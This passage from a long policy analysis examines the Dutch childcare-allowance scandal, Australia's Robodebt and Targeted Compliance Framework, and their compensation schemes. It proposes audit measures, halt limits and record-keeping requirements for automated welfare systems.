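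Palmen could not take her advice past the managers she was criticising. The 2020 committee noted a similar weakness in the position of the office's legal adviser, who was supposed to check that the office applied the law correctly but was not independent of the rest of the tax authority.

### Why ministers thought CAF 11 was an isolated case

The National Ombudsman recommended that the office apologise to the parents, compensate them and reassess rejected objections within three months. Officials assured ministers that the problem could not recur because the office had changed its methods in 2016. In September 2017 Wiebes told parliament that there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic.

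Snel took over in October and did not ask whether other families had had the same experience. The 2016 change of method mattered for future cases but did not help parents whose payments the office had already stopped. The team had also run investigations before CAF 11, as its number suggests.

Snel could have tested the claim with little work by having someone outside the benefits office read five random files from each of the other CAF cases. If half the files in a case had the same faults, the chance that all five would be free of them was about 3 percent. Instead, he began to doubt the claim in March 2019, and government auditors started examining the other cases that September.

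### The Australian warnings

| Date | Who received it | Warning | Response | Time to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2016 | DHS | Public criticism that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful | Paused the online system in January 2017 but kept averaging | 2 years 11 months |
| 19 February 2017 | DSS | The Ombudsman asked for any legal advice on averaging | Left out its 2014 advice, then supplied it with a misleading explanation | 2 years 9 months |
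| 7 April 2017 | DHS and DSS | The Ombudsman's report criticised how the system treated people but found it consistent with the law | Improved the system and resumed it | 2 years 7 months |
| 2018 | DHS's chief counsel | The head of DHS raised concerns about whether the scheme was lawful | DHS kept averaging | 11 to 23 months |
| September 2019 | The government | The Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law | Announced the end in November | About 2 months |

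The pause of January 2017 was a missed opportunity. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, DHS used it to fix problems that recipients had experienced with the new system. But critics had also questioned whether averaging was accurate and lawful, and improving the website or letters could not resolve those concerns.

### How Serena Wilson misled the Ombudsman

The Dutch Ombudsman described what happened correctly, but ministers applied his findings too narrowly. The Australian Ombudsman reached the wrong conclusion about the law after DSS misled him.

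DSS first replied to the Ombudsman's request on 23 February 2017 but left out the 2014 advice, which warned that averaging might conflict with social security law. The Ombudsman's office asked again the next day. On 1 March DSS sent that advice with a newer opinion, which it had obtained after the Ombudsman began investigating. DSS said that DHS had adjusted its use of averaging after DSS raised concerns in early 2015, that DSS had therefore stopped insisting on new legislation, and that the 2014 advice was about a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that Wilson, a senior DSS official, omitted the advice from the first reply and knew that all three statements in the second were misleading.

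The Ombudsman had the 2014 advice for more than five weeks before he published his report. He could have exposed the false explanation by comparing the advice with DSS's instructions to its lawyers, which described the proposal they had to assess. The Royal Commission found that DSS deliberately withheld those instructions. It also found that the 2017 opinion was wrong and that its author wrote it under pressure. An investigator should therefore ask for the instructions along with any legal advice, and speak to the lawyer in private.

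The finding against Wilson rests on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. She told the NACC that she had probably left out the advice, but prosecutors cannot use that evidence. The NACC thought that without it, a jury could not rule out that she had not removed the advice and had believed the explanation.

The investigation ended the automatic penalty for people who had not been in contact with DHS. But DHS could cite the report's conclusion about the law in answer to critics who called the scheme unlawful, and it kept using averaging for another two and a half years.

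### The PwC review and the later legal advice

In February 2017, DHS also hired the consulting firm PwC, for A$853,859 before tax, to review its compliance work. PwC's plan included a question about the legal basis of the department's rules, but the assignment did not cover whether averaging produced accurate debts.

Money soon became the priority. On 9 March a PwC partner wrote to a colleague that DHS expected "a significant shortfall relative to the savings targets" and seemed "desperate to stem the bleeding". PwC developed new criteria to select people more likely to have a debt. If DHS had calculated earlier debts by averaging, these criteria would mainly have selected more people for whom averaging produced a debt, whether or not they owed anything.

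Late on 17 April, DHS deputy secretary Malisa Golightly asked PwC to add a clear statement that the online approach was sound, if that was its view, because the media had questioned the approach. PwC agreed 13 minutes later. Two days later, it presented its results to Golightly, DHS head Kathryn Campbell and the minister's chief of staff.

PwC had a draft report by 10 April but never delivered the final version, although DHS paid the full fee. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had told PwC not to provide it, to keep the Ombudsman from learning that the scheme was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared her of corrupt conduct and found no record of such an instruction in the documents it obtained from PwC. Even a finished report might have missed the central fault, given what the assignment left out.

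Campbell's successor, Renee Leon, raised concerns about the law with DHS's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, in 2018. The Royal Commission found that Musolino had dishonestly overstated the arguments for averaging in her reply. The NACC examined the same events and found no corrupt conduct.

The Solicitor-General's advice of September 2019 had a much greater effect, since the government announced the end of the practice about two months later. If DHS had asked for such an opinion during the pause of January 2017, the answer would probably have been the same, and the scheme could have ended more than two years earlier.

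### How savings targets discouraged corrections

The Dutch benefits office received €25 million a year for extra checks and had to earn it back. The money could fund about 100 full-time staff, so each had to recoup €250,000 a year. Setting an allowance at zero yielded €5,400 on average, so each employee needed about 46 such cases a year. If those parents had failed to prove a tenth of their costs, a proportional correction would have yielded €540 per case, and each employee would have needed about 463 cases. The real returns were more mixed, because the checks also covered other allowances and, according to Blankestijn, stopped applicants who had no entitlement at all.

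Of the €25 million, Asscher's ministry contributed €16.5 million from its childcare budget, and Blankestijn testified that the ministries wanted their money back. His ministry, whose officials declined to soften the rule in 2015, therefore had a financial interest in strict checks. There is no direct evidence that this influenced the officials.

The effect on objections is better documented. In December 2018, on her second day as director, Blankestijn's successor had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks. To meet its target, the office had moved the staff who should have been handling objections and correcting past mistakes to checks for new overpayments.

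In Australia, the government had counted Robodebt's savings in its 2015 budget, so ending the scheme would have left a visible gap, while the possible cost of refunds was much less visible. By September 2019 the scheme had recouped A$179 million more than it had cost, and the later repayments came to A$751 million. If p is the probability that averaging was unlawful and the government would have to repay that sum, the expected gain in millions is 179 − 751p, which falls to zero when p is 24 percent. On these figures, which nobody had in 2017, a one-in-four chance of losing in court would have made the scheme a bad investment, even before counting any harm to recipients.

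### Political pressure, the media and parliament

The second Dutch parliamentary inquiry looked for causes across the whole benefits system. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), concluded that members of parliament and journalists had helped drive a tougher fraud policy, and that one-sided stories had dominated the debate. It also criticised parliament for passing poor laws and failing to repair them, and the cabinet for budget cuts and savings targets that rewarded officials for finding fraud "even where none existed".

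The benefits office adopted its strict reading of the law in 2009 or early 2010, at least three years before the outcry over the Bulgarian gang, so the outcry cannot have been the reason for it. The 2010 coalition agreement had also promised a tougher line on benefit fraud before the outcry.

The outcry helps explain why the office applied the rule more aggressively from 2013. Weekers visited its staff that June and told them enough was enough. In February 2014 the tax authority's anti-fraud managers lowered the standard for stopping payments from serious doubt to reasonable doubt. Blankestijn testified that one reason was that staff were under great pressure to tackle fraud.

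In late 2013, a committee of ministers tried to moderate the tone by telling parliament that mistakes were different from fraud and that enforcement should be proportionate. The 2020 committee found that the ministers had virtually no influence on the office's methods. Its staff still had the same targets and strict instructions.

Parliament's record is mixed. In 2010 the House passed a motion asking the government to reclaim money from fraudulent agencies instead of from parents who had acted in good faith. The government replied that parents could hold the agency liable, although De Appelbloesem had already gone bankrupt. The House later rejected a motion for an independent examination of the reclaims, and another for the milder policy of reclaiming only the unpaid contributions from victims of De Parel.

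This was partly because ministers gave the House incomplete and sometimes false answers. But persistent members of parliament and journalists eventually forced the change. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and at RTL Nieuws asked questions before Snel decided in June 2019 that the CAF 11 parents should be compensated. Political pressure explains the scale of the harm and the long delay better than it explains the original rule, which officials chose and judges upheld.

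### Measurements that would have exposed the failure

Reports on the Dutch childcare allowance focused on large totals and performance targets. Neither these measures nor Australia's savings figures could show whether individual debts were correct.

A better measure is the share of debts reduced among those for which the person supplied evidence. Suppose the agency raises 100,000 debts, 20,000 people send payslips, and 16,000 of their debts are reduced. The agency could report that it reduced 16 percent of its debts, but 80 percent of those checked against payslips were too high. People with wrong debts may be more likely to send evidence, so the true rate for all debts could be lower. To find out, the agency has to recalculate a random sample of all debts, including those of people who never replied.

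The all-or-nothing rule needs a different measure, because the office often had the right facts. The office could have divided each reclaim by the allowance paid on the costs the parent had failed to prove. A proportional correction gives a ratio of 1. In the case of the missing €115.44, the ratio was about 103 if the state covered 80 percent of the costs. Managers should look at the highest ratios as well as the average, because zero awards were a small minority of reclaims and an average could hide them.

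A small sample is enough to reveal a very common fault. The government's later check found that 94 percent of the labels of malice or gross negligence were unjustified by the standards of 2020. At that rate, ten random files, which a manager could have read in a day, would include at least eight unjustified labels about 98 percent of the time.

### When to halt a scheme

An agency should choose its limits before the scheme starts, when nobody has a failing programme to defend. The limits below are examples, and the right numbers depend on how much harm a wrong debt does.

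| What the agency checks | Limit | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random debts a month, recalculated from original records | More than 5 are over 10 percent too high | New debts calculated by that method |
| Debts for which people supplied evidence | More than 20 percent fall | New debts, until it has checked a random sample |
| Reclaim divided by the allowance paid on unproved costs | Above 2 | Collection of that debt |
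| Objections | Past the legal deadline | Collection of the disputed debt |
| Written legal advice or a ruling that the method may be unlawful | No independent answer within eight weeks | New debts and collection |

The first limit would rarely cause a false alarm. If 2 percent of debts were that far wrong, a sample of 100 would exceed the limit less than 2 percent of the time. If 10 percent were that far wrong, the sample would exceed it about 94 percent of the time, and a method with a higher error rate would almost certainly exceed it in the first month.

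A three-month halt to Robodebt would have delayed less than A$50 million in recoveries, based on the scheme's average of about A$16 million a month from mid-2015 to September 2019. At 3 percent interest, that delay would have cost the government around A$350,000. Some people would have been harder to trace afterwards, and DHS would still have had to pay its staff, who could have spent the time recalculating debts. If the debts were valid, the government would still have collected most of the money.

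The person who can order a halt should not also be responsible for meeting the savings target. The halt should stop the collection of existing debts as well as the issuing of new ones. In the summer of 2019 Snel knew that officials had wrongly treated parents as potential fraudsters, yet he let forced collection continue in other CAF cases until the House insisted on a suspension in November.

Restarting a scheme should require evidence about the fault that halted it. In 2017 DHS would have had to show that averaged debts matched people's payslips. Its own 2014 analysis suggests that it would have failed, because 95 percent of the averaged debts differed from the manual result.

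## Repaying and compensating people

After a scheme stops, people still need to get back the money the agency collected from them, and a refund alone does not make up for a lost home or years of debt. An agency can pay refunds knowing only what each person paid, but compensating people for harm also requires someone to decide whom the scheme harmed and how badly. Both governments have taken years over these decisions.

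### Refunds in Australia

The Australian government decided Robodebt refunds solely by whether it had used averaged income to calculate the debt. On that basis it repaid about A$750 million to some 381,000 people and stopped pursuing roughly A$1 billion in other debts.

Some of these people had been overpaid but got their money back anyway. Staff would have needed payslips up to ten years old to identify them. The cost of these mistakes was limited because nobody got back more than they had paid.

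The 2021 class action settlement added A$112 million in compensation for about 400,000 people, or roughly A$280 each before legal costs. If the government had held an average refund of A$2,000 for three years, A$280 would equal interest of less than 5 percent a year. The payment would then include nothing for distress or for the cost of loans people took out to pay false debts.

### The second Australian settlement

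People had to wait five more years for a second settlement with larger payments, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026 after new evidence reopened the case. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The people who represented the class will receive between A$20,000 and A$25,000 each. The payments are due before the end of 2026.

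The first settlement covered more than three times as many people, so most of them will receive nothing from the second.

In September 2026 the government announced a bill to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits. The exemption matters most to people who still receive benefits. Without it, under the simplified taper in the café worker's example, a person with no other income could lose A$500 in benefits if Centrelink counted the whole A$3,800 in one fortnight, or about A$600 if it spread the sum evenly over a year. Someone who already earned more than the free amount could lose A$1,900, half of the payment.

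### The flat payment of €30,000

In December 2020 the Dutch cabinet decided to pay at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. It had initially expected several thousand victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). By the end of September 2021 more than 47,000 parents had come forward. Around that time, the Council of State warned the cabinet in an unpublished opinion that the process had "become too complex" and that the intended speed was becoming unattainable, according to NL Times' *Council of State concerned compensation scheme for child benefits scandal victims will* (2021).

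With a flat sum, staff do not have to calculate each family's losses before paying. But the sum of €30,000 bore little relation to what parents had lost. It was more than five times the average reclaim of €5,400 when a family's award was cut to zero, yet it would cover only 15 percent of a €200,000 loss.

Staff also had to decide who was a victim, and about a third of the parents they eventually recognised had failed the quick first check. Staff had completed nearly all the individual assessments by the end of 2025, about five years after the cabinet announced the payment, according to the government's progress report for the first half of 2026, which 1848.nl posted as *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

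### Two main routes to further damages

Parents whose losses exceeded the standard compensation can claim their actual damage. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) compares the two routes most of them choose between. Parents can tell their story to the Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which then works out an amount, or they can list their losses themselves on MijnHerstel, a government website that opened last winter. Both routes use the same principles.

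| | SGH | MijnHerstel |
|---|---|---|
| How parents claim | They tell their story to the foundation | They enter their losses online |
| Share of parents who choose it | About four in five | About one in five |
| Time to an offer | About three months | As little as one month |
| Queue before the start | In some regions | None |

The finance ministry had hoped that more parents would choose the faster route. Parents' preference for SGH is understandable, since many lost their allowance over paperwork and may not want to make their case on another government form, but it has overloaded the foundation. *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, cites a report in Trouw that parents wait 180 days before SGH takes up their claim.

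By the end of 2027, the government wants to make an offer to every parent entitled to further damages. In September 2026 Palmen, now the state secretary, told parliament that SGH was completing about 300 cases a month but needed to complete at least 675. She set up a taskforce to speed up the work and warned that it might ask more of parents and their lawyers, some of whom handle many files at once. About 1,000 parents had registered with the foundation but taken no further step.

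SGH would complete about 10,000 cases between October 2026 and the end of 2027 at 675 a month, but would need until the middle of 2029 at 300 a month. In a letter of 12 October, posted by 1848.nl as *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), the government also blamed the slow handling of objections to the individual assessments. Even if SGH finishes by the end of 2027, municipalities would support affected families until at least 2030 under a bill described in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026).

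### Why the courts stopped fining the benefits office for delays

Dutch courts can order an agency that misses a deadline to pay the applicant a daily penalty. In June 2026 the Council of State set this penalty at zero for late decisions on actual damage, because the benefits office was so overloaded that penalties could not make it faster. Two lower courts continued to impose penalties, arguing that parents would otherwise have no way to obtain a decision, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026).

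On 2 December the Council of State (Raad van State) overruled one of those courts and kept the penalty at zero until 3 June 2027. According to its announcement, *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen op aanvragen* (2026), about 16,000 parents were waiting for a decision. In mid-August the office was working on only 2,770 of those claims. The office could not tell the judges how long a claim normally takes, so they used the statutory period of two weeks, though they knew it was unrealistic.

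The judges acknowledged that this is hard to reconcile with effective legal protection. Their reasoning is still convincing for an office with a fixed number of staff, because a penalty that moves one parent up the queue moves others down, and parents with a lawyer are the most likely to request a penalty. For late decisions on objections, where the judges could set a longer deadline of 60 weeks, they kept a penalty of €100 a day, up to €15,000.

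The waiting parents had claims with SGH, MijnHerstel and an older committee on actual damage. In late September the government added a fourth route, in which staff calculate the exact loss instead of using standard amounts. Its design was still unclear in December, but parents could already switch to it from SGH or MijnHerstel. Exact calculation may produce fairer awards for unusual losses, but it could also lengthen the delay if many parents start again.

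### The 20,000 parents who may not have been victims

NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents recognised as victims were not victims. The report concerns one test for recognition. The government had decided that the tax authority was biased against parents if it stopped their allowance without first sending a letter, because they had no chance to show they were entitled to it. Staff in the recovery operation recognised many parents on this ground.

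Officials had warned from the start that many of these parents did receive letters. The tax authority had a register of its letters, but successive state secretaries prevented staff from using it, according to NRC's sources. The ministry replied that it had decided to believe the parents because of a "widely shared assumption" that the register was incomplete. Government auditors have since found the register accurate.

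Paying 20,000 parents €30,000 each comes to €600 million, almost half of the roughly €1.3 billion the government had spent on the basic €30,000 payments by the end of 2025. The true cost would be higher because some parents received much more.

The test can go wrong if staff look only in the parents' own files. Suppose, for illustration, that the authority sent a warning to 800 of 1,000 parents, but half of those letters are missing from the files. Staff would find no letter for 600 parents, 400 of whom had been sent one. Two-thirds of the parents they recognise on this ground would therefore not meet the test.

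NRC's figure also has a weakness, because a letter shows only that a parent had a chance to send documents. The reclaim could still be unfair. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a parent who answered every letter could lose a year's allowance over a gap of 1 percent. The scandal harmed any such parents among the 20,000, even though staff recognised them for the wrong reason.

The ministry could estimate the true number by reassessing a random sample of files. If independent assessors examined 400 of the roughly 44,000 files, they could estimate the share of wrong decisions to within about five percentage points. At ten hours a file, this would take one person less than three years. Hart van Nederland reports that the cabinet has no plan to find out how much it wrongly paid.

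It also does not plan to reclaim the money. That choice is easier to defend, because the parents relied on an official decision and many have presumably spent what they received. Demanding €30,000 from them years later would create the kind of debt the payment was meant to remedy.

But the same parents can still claim further damages. If they claim at the same rate as other recognised parents, they account for about 7,300 of the 16,000 claims now waiting. NRC's sources said wrongly recognising parents as victims had delayed help for real victims, and the length of this queue makes that plausible.

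### Two cases brought by victims' children

Children of recognised parents receive a fixed sum that depends on their age. In 2026 the courts decided two cases in which children asked for more.

The first family had received more than €690,000. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026) retells NRC's account of the case. The tax authority had reclaimed tens of thousands of euros from the mother for the years 2006 to 2009, including almost €50,000 for childcare that, it said, nobody could show the children had attended. The ministry later recognised her as a victim because it assumed the authority had stopped her allowance without warning.

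Two of her children, now adults, sued for more than the €8,000 and €10,000 they had been paid. The ministry then used the letter register in its defence, which showed repeated requests for evidence between 2007 and 2009. The Midden-Nederland court concluded that the authority had not been biased against the mother and that the reclaims were lawful. The children's lawyer called this reasoning too simple and said an appeal was likely.

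In the second case, however, the district court in The Hague held the State liable on 25 November 2026 to three children whose mother had lost more than €200,000 over eight years through reclaims and withheld payments. Van Arendonk (2026) reports in *Rechter oordeelt* that the family lost its home twice. The mother later received nearly €200,000 in compensation, but all of it went to her debts. The children had each received €6,000 or €8,000.

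Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* explains the judges' reasoning. The State had already accepted liability to the mother, but this did not automatically give her children a claim, because the rules it broke protect parents as applicants. The judges relied instead on an unwritten duty of care. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires governments to weigh children's interests in decisions that affect them. The State could have foreseen serious hardship because it was also deducting the debts from the family's other benefits, yet it had not taken enough account of the children.

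The judges stressed that the case was exceptional and that the State is not liable to every affected child. There are signs that other problems in the family also harmed the children. The judges have not yet set the damages, and they urged both sides to settle.

Judging each case individually made it possible to distinguish between these families, which the recovery operation had not done when it recognised both mothers. But each case required a lawsuit, and the judges in The Hague still cannot put an amount on the harm.

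### Is a blanket rule faster?

The experience of the Netherlands and Australia supports only part of the usual argument that a generous rule for everyone is fast but pays some of the wrong people, while individual assessment is accurate but slow.

| Measure | People | Money | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian refunds | About 381,000 | About A$750 million | Promised in May 2020 | Included some real overpayments |
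| First Australian settlement | About 400,000 | A$112 million in compensation | Approved in June 2021 | Very small payments |
| Second Australian settlement | About 125,000 | A$475 million | Approved in June 2026 | Left out most people in the first settlement |
| Dutch €30,000 payment | About 43,300 by the end of 2025 | At least €1.3 billion | Announced in December 2020; assessments nearly complete five years later | At least 20,000 paid in error, if NRC is right |
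| Dutch claims for actual damage | About 16,000 still waiting | Depends on the claim | Offers planned by the end of 2027 | Long delays |

The Australian refunds applied to everyone whose debt came from averaging, and the government could identify those people from its own calculations. The Dutch payment was a fixed amount, but staff had to decide whether each parent was a victim. A fixed amount saves little time if staff must read a file to decide who gets it. If each of the 69,577 applications took ten hours, 200 assessors working 35 hours a week for 44 weeks a year would need about two and a quarter years.

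The Dutch government ignored the letter register, but checking it would have improved accuracy with little delay, since staff could have looked up a parent in a few minutes. An error of €600 million comes to about €13,700 for each of the roughly 43,750 recognised parents, far more than such a check would have cost.

The ministry had a serious reason to be generous, since parents whom the government had already disbelieved once might otherwise have had to prove their innocence to it again. Giving them the benefit of the doubt is right where the agency's records are missing or unreliable, but it is not a good reason to avoid checking whether the records are reliable.

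A government can also pay in stages. If the ministry had paid €5,000 immediately and the other €25,000 after checking the register, wrongly paying 20,000 parents would have cost €100 million instead of €600 million, provided the check caught them all. The first payment would almost have covered the average reclaim after a zero award. Parents with much larger debts would have needed more help immediately, and staff could have found them by sorting the reclaims by size.

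Tying payments to the amount an agency took, as Australia did with its refunds, limits the cost of errors further. But it works badly when the harm is out of proportion to the debt. A man who loses his flat because of a A$2,000 debt needs more than A$2,000, and there is no good substitute for assessing his case individually.

### The records needed to reverse errors

On the same day as the ruling on the children, the Council of State decided a case about missing records. Dutch law provides a payment for parents whom officials wrongly labelled as acting with malice or gross negligence. A woman applied for it, but the office refused because it found no sign of the label in its systems. She objected that she could not check this.

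The label can appear in several systems, and the office has changed its search method over the years, most recently in March 2026. The judges had staff demonstrate the search in court. According to Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie bij hersteloperatie* (2026), the office does not have to hand over its whole collection file when it refuses such a payment. But if it turned down a repayment plan for another reason, it must produce the documents that show this. If it finds nothing about repayment plans, it must explain which systems it searched and how, and respond to the parent's evidence. The office has ten weeks to decide the woman's case again.

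In the letter cases the government ignored existing records, while here the office relied on the absence of a record without showing that it had searched properly. A designer can prevent both problems by deciding what to store before the system issues its first debt.

| Record | What staff can do with it |
|---|---|
| The method, program version and figures behind each debt | Find every debt that a court ruling affects |
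| Each letter's text, date and address, and whether it came back | Establish who had a chance to respond |
| Every payment, deduction and seized tax refund, linked to a debt | Calculate refunds and see the total burden on a family |
| The evidence a person sent, and the reason an official rejected it | Recalculate the debt without asking for it again |
| Any accusation of bad faith, with its author, reason and consequences | Withdraw it and undo its effects |

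The agency should also test whether its records are complete. Staff could collect 200 old letters from court files, parents' own papers and other outside sources, and look for each one in the register. If they found all 200, the share of letters missing from the register would probably be below 1.5 percent. This test would have taken a few days in 2020 and could have settled the argument about the Dutch register before the government paid anyone. It would show only that the authority sent the letters, and some may not have reached people, as when Deanna Amato's went to an old address.

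Agencies should not keep all personal data indefinitely, because old data can also do harm. DHS kept matched tax data that it should have destroyed, then used the data to raise debts. An agency can delete data that led to no decision and keep the evidence for a debt as long as it can collect the debt or the person can challenge it. If it deletes that evidence earlier, it should cancel any unpaid part of the debt, because nobody could then check whether the person owed it.

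## Approving a new automated system

The law gives someone approving an automated welfare system in late 2026 less help than they might expect after the two scandals. Australia has promised general rules for automated decisions but has not passed them. Dutch and EU law have changed more, though the EU's AI Act probably does not cover software as simple as Robodebt's.

### Australia's promised legal framework

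The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. People would have a clear way to have decisions reviewed. According to iTnews' *Gov to make automated decision-making transparent*, agencies would explain in plain language how each process works and let independent experts examine the algorithms and business rules. Business rules are the written instructions that programmers turn into software.

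In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only "in principle", in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). The count of 57 includes a closing observation on the secrecy of cabinet documents, which the government did not accept. The government committed to developing the legal framework. It said only that it would consider creating the monitoring body or giving the job to an existing one, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported.

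The government then consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. Eighteen months later, its list of AI priorities still included a promise to "develop a framework". Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) dates the list to 20 July 2026. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, spoke of a clear code of practice for the whole public service, according to The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*. A code is quicker to write than a statute, but a person harmed by a breach of it may have no remedy unless a statute makes the code binding.

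Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill's main elements as openness about where agencies use automation, a power for humans to override high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. The parliamentary tracker OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) records no vote on it. Private members' bills rarely pass without government support, so an approver cannot rely on this one becoming law.

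From 10 December 2026, a narrower rule in Australia's Privacy Act requires agencies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use for decisions that significantly affect people. The rule covers simple software as well as AI. The Law Council of Australia's *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) commented in July on guidance the regulator has been preparing. The rule would have required DHS to disclose that it used tax data, but recipients could not have learned from the policy how DHS had calculated a particular debt.

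The Commonwealth Ombudsman's March 2025 guide advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating any discretion, and to test software against the legislation before and after launch. But agencies have no general legal duty to follow it.

### The Dutch hardship clause and proportionality

Dutch lawmakers have since added the protection that the cabinet refused in 2004. A 2020 amendment added a hardship clause to the general act on means-tested benefits, which lets the minister grant relief from seriously unfair results. Another amendment, in force since 2021, made proportionality part of the rules on reclaiming benefits. The benefits office can therefore no longer argue, as it did in 2016, that the law leaves it no choice.

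The Council of State has also changed the general law. In February 2022 it gave up its very restrained test of proportionality. Judges now look more closely at whether a decision is suitable, necessary and balanced, especially when it does serious harm. In March 2023 it ruled that, even when a statute leaves officials no choice, judges can decline to apply a provision strictly if special circumstances that lawmakers did not take into account would make the result disproportionate. In 2024 the government published a draft bill for consultation that would write more of this into the General Administrative Law Act.

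These changes would have helped many of the parents who lost in court before 2019, but they still depend on someone noticing the unfair case. An approver should ask to see where in the software an official can reduce a claim on grounds of hardship, and how often officials have done so.

### Why the EU's AI Act may not cover simple software

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. These systems must meet requirements for data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Public bodies that use them must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights.

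But the act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging followed such rules, so it would probably fall outside the definition, as would a program that sets an allowance at zero when a document is missing.

The Dutch risk-classification model, by contrast, derived patterns from past applications, so it would very likely count as AI. An authority that used such a model to reclaim benefits would have to treat it as high-risk. The act would therefore have covered the software that helped choose which parents to check, but not the rule that made them repay a whole year's allowance.

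The act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. An agency buying software now will probably still be using it then, so it makes sense to design for the requirements from the start.

EU data protection law reaches further because it applies whether or not the software counts as AI. By default it prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect a person. Member states can make exceptions by law, and the Netherlands has done so for many routine government decisions that do not involve profiling. People also have a right to an explanation. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that a complex description of an algorithm is not enough, and the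 Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explanations in April 2026. Under such a rule, DHS would have had to tell Deanna Amato, in words she could follow, that it had averaged her income.

### How Australian jobseekers lose their payments

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework shows how a system can become unlawful without anybody changing the software. Since 2018, the framework has penalised jobseekers who miss compulsory tasks, such as appointments or job applications. Private employment companies set most of the tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia reduces and cancels payments.

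A jobseeker gets a demerit for missing a task without a valid reason. After five demerits and two checks on whether the tasks are within their abilities, they enter the "penalty zone". They lose one week's payment for the first failure in the zone and two weeks' payment for the second. The third failure cancels the payment, and they must wait four weeks and apply again. Someone with a partner, paid A$715.10 a fortnight at the 2025 rate, would lose A$1,430 over those four weeks.

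Until April 2022, the law stated that the department "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed to meet requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". The government's explanatory memorandum gives the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day. Officials could now decide that such a person had no reasonable excuse but should keep the payment.

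The software cancelled payments as before. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an officer at Services Australia decided whether the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse. If the officer recorded that there was none, the system cancelled the payment immediately. The officers did not consider whether cancellation was appropriate, and the Ombudsman concluded that these cancellations were unlawful.

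A person had reviewed every one of these cases, but only to decide the question set by the old law. An approver could have found the fault by checking whether the officer's screen had an option to record "no excuse, but do not cancel".

### Why the department's checks missed the error

DEWR's policy staff believed the amendment would only bring the law into line with existing practice. They assumed the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. The lawyers told the Ombudsman's office that the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

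Services Australia nearly caught the mistake. In April 2021 it asked about the removal of "must" and told DEWR that it was "critically important" to meet. The two agencies discussed the bill at a meeting four days later, and DEWR then wrote that no changes to processes were expected. Services Australia raised no further concerns. It could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached its view.

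Later checks had little chance of finding the error. DEWR tested whether new software releases followed its business rules, so software that correctly followed outdated rules would pass. Services Australia's quality checks rested on the same assumption that automatic cancellation was lawful. A rule requiring tests whenever programmers change the software would not have helped either, because only the law had changed.

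Auditing the results would have exposed the fault. The system cancelled about 36 people's payments a month under this power. If officers with a real choice would have spared 5 percent of the people without an excuse, the chance of their sparing nobody in 100 cases would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. After three months, an auditor who counted how often officers had used their new discretion would have found no uses in more than 100 cases, and would have had good reason to investigate.

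DEWR learned of the problem in September 2023, when outside lawyers noticed it while advising on something else. It took almost six weeks to request legal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped these cancellations on 4 July. At the average rate, roughly 350 people lost their payments between the lawyers' warning and the pause, about 140 of them after the draft advice. Paying all 350 for the four weeks would have cost less than A$600,000 at the higher standard rate of A$836.50 a fortnight. The Ombudsman accepted that DEWR may not have had to act on the first warning, but thought it should have stopped the cancellations well before July. An eight-week limit for getting an independent legal answer would have halted them in November 2023.

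### How many people were affected

Cancellations under the changed provision affected 964 people from April 2022 to July 2024. The figure of 9,642 in IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* mistakenly includes a footnote number from the Ombudsman's report as its last digit. Shepparton News and the welfare council ACOSS (2025) also give 964.

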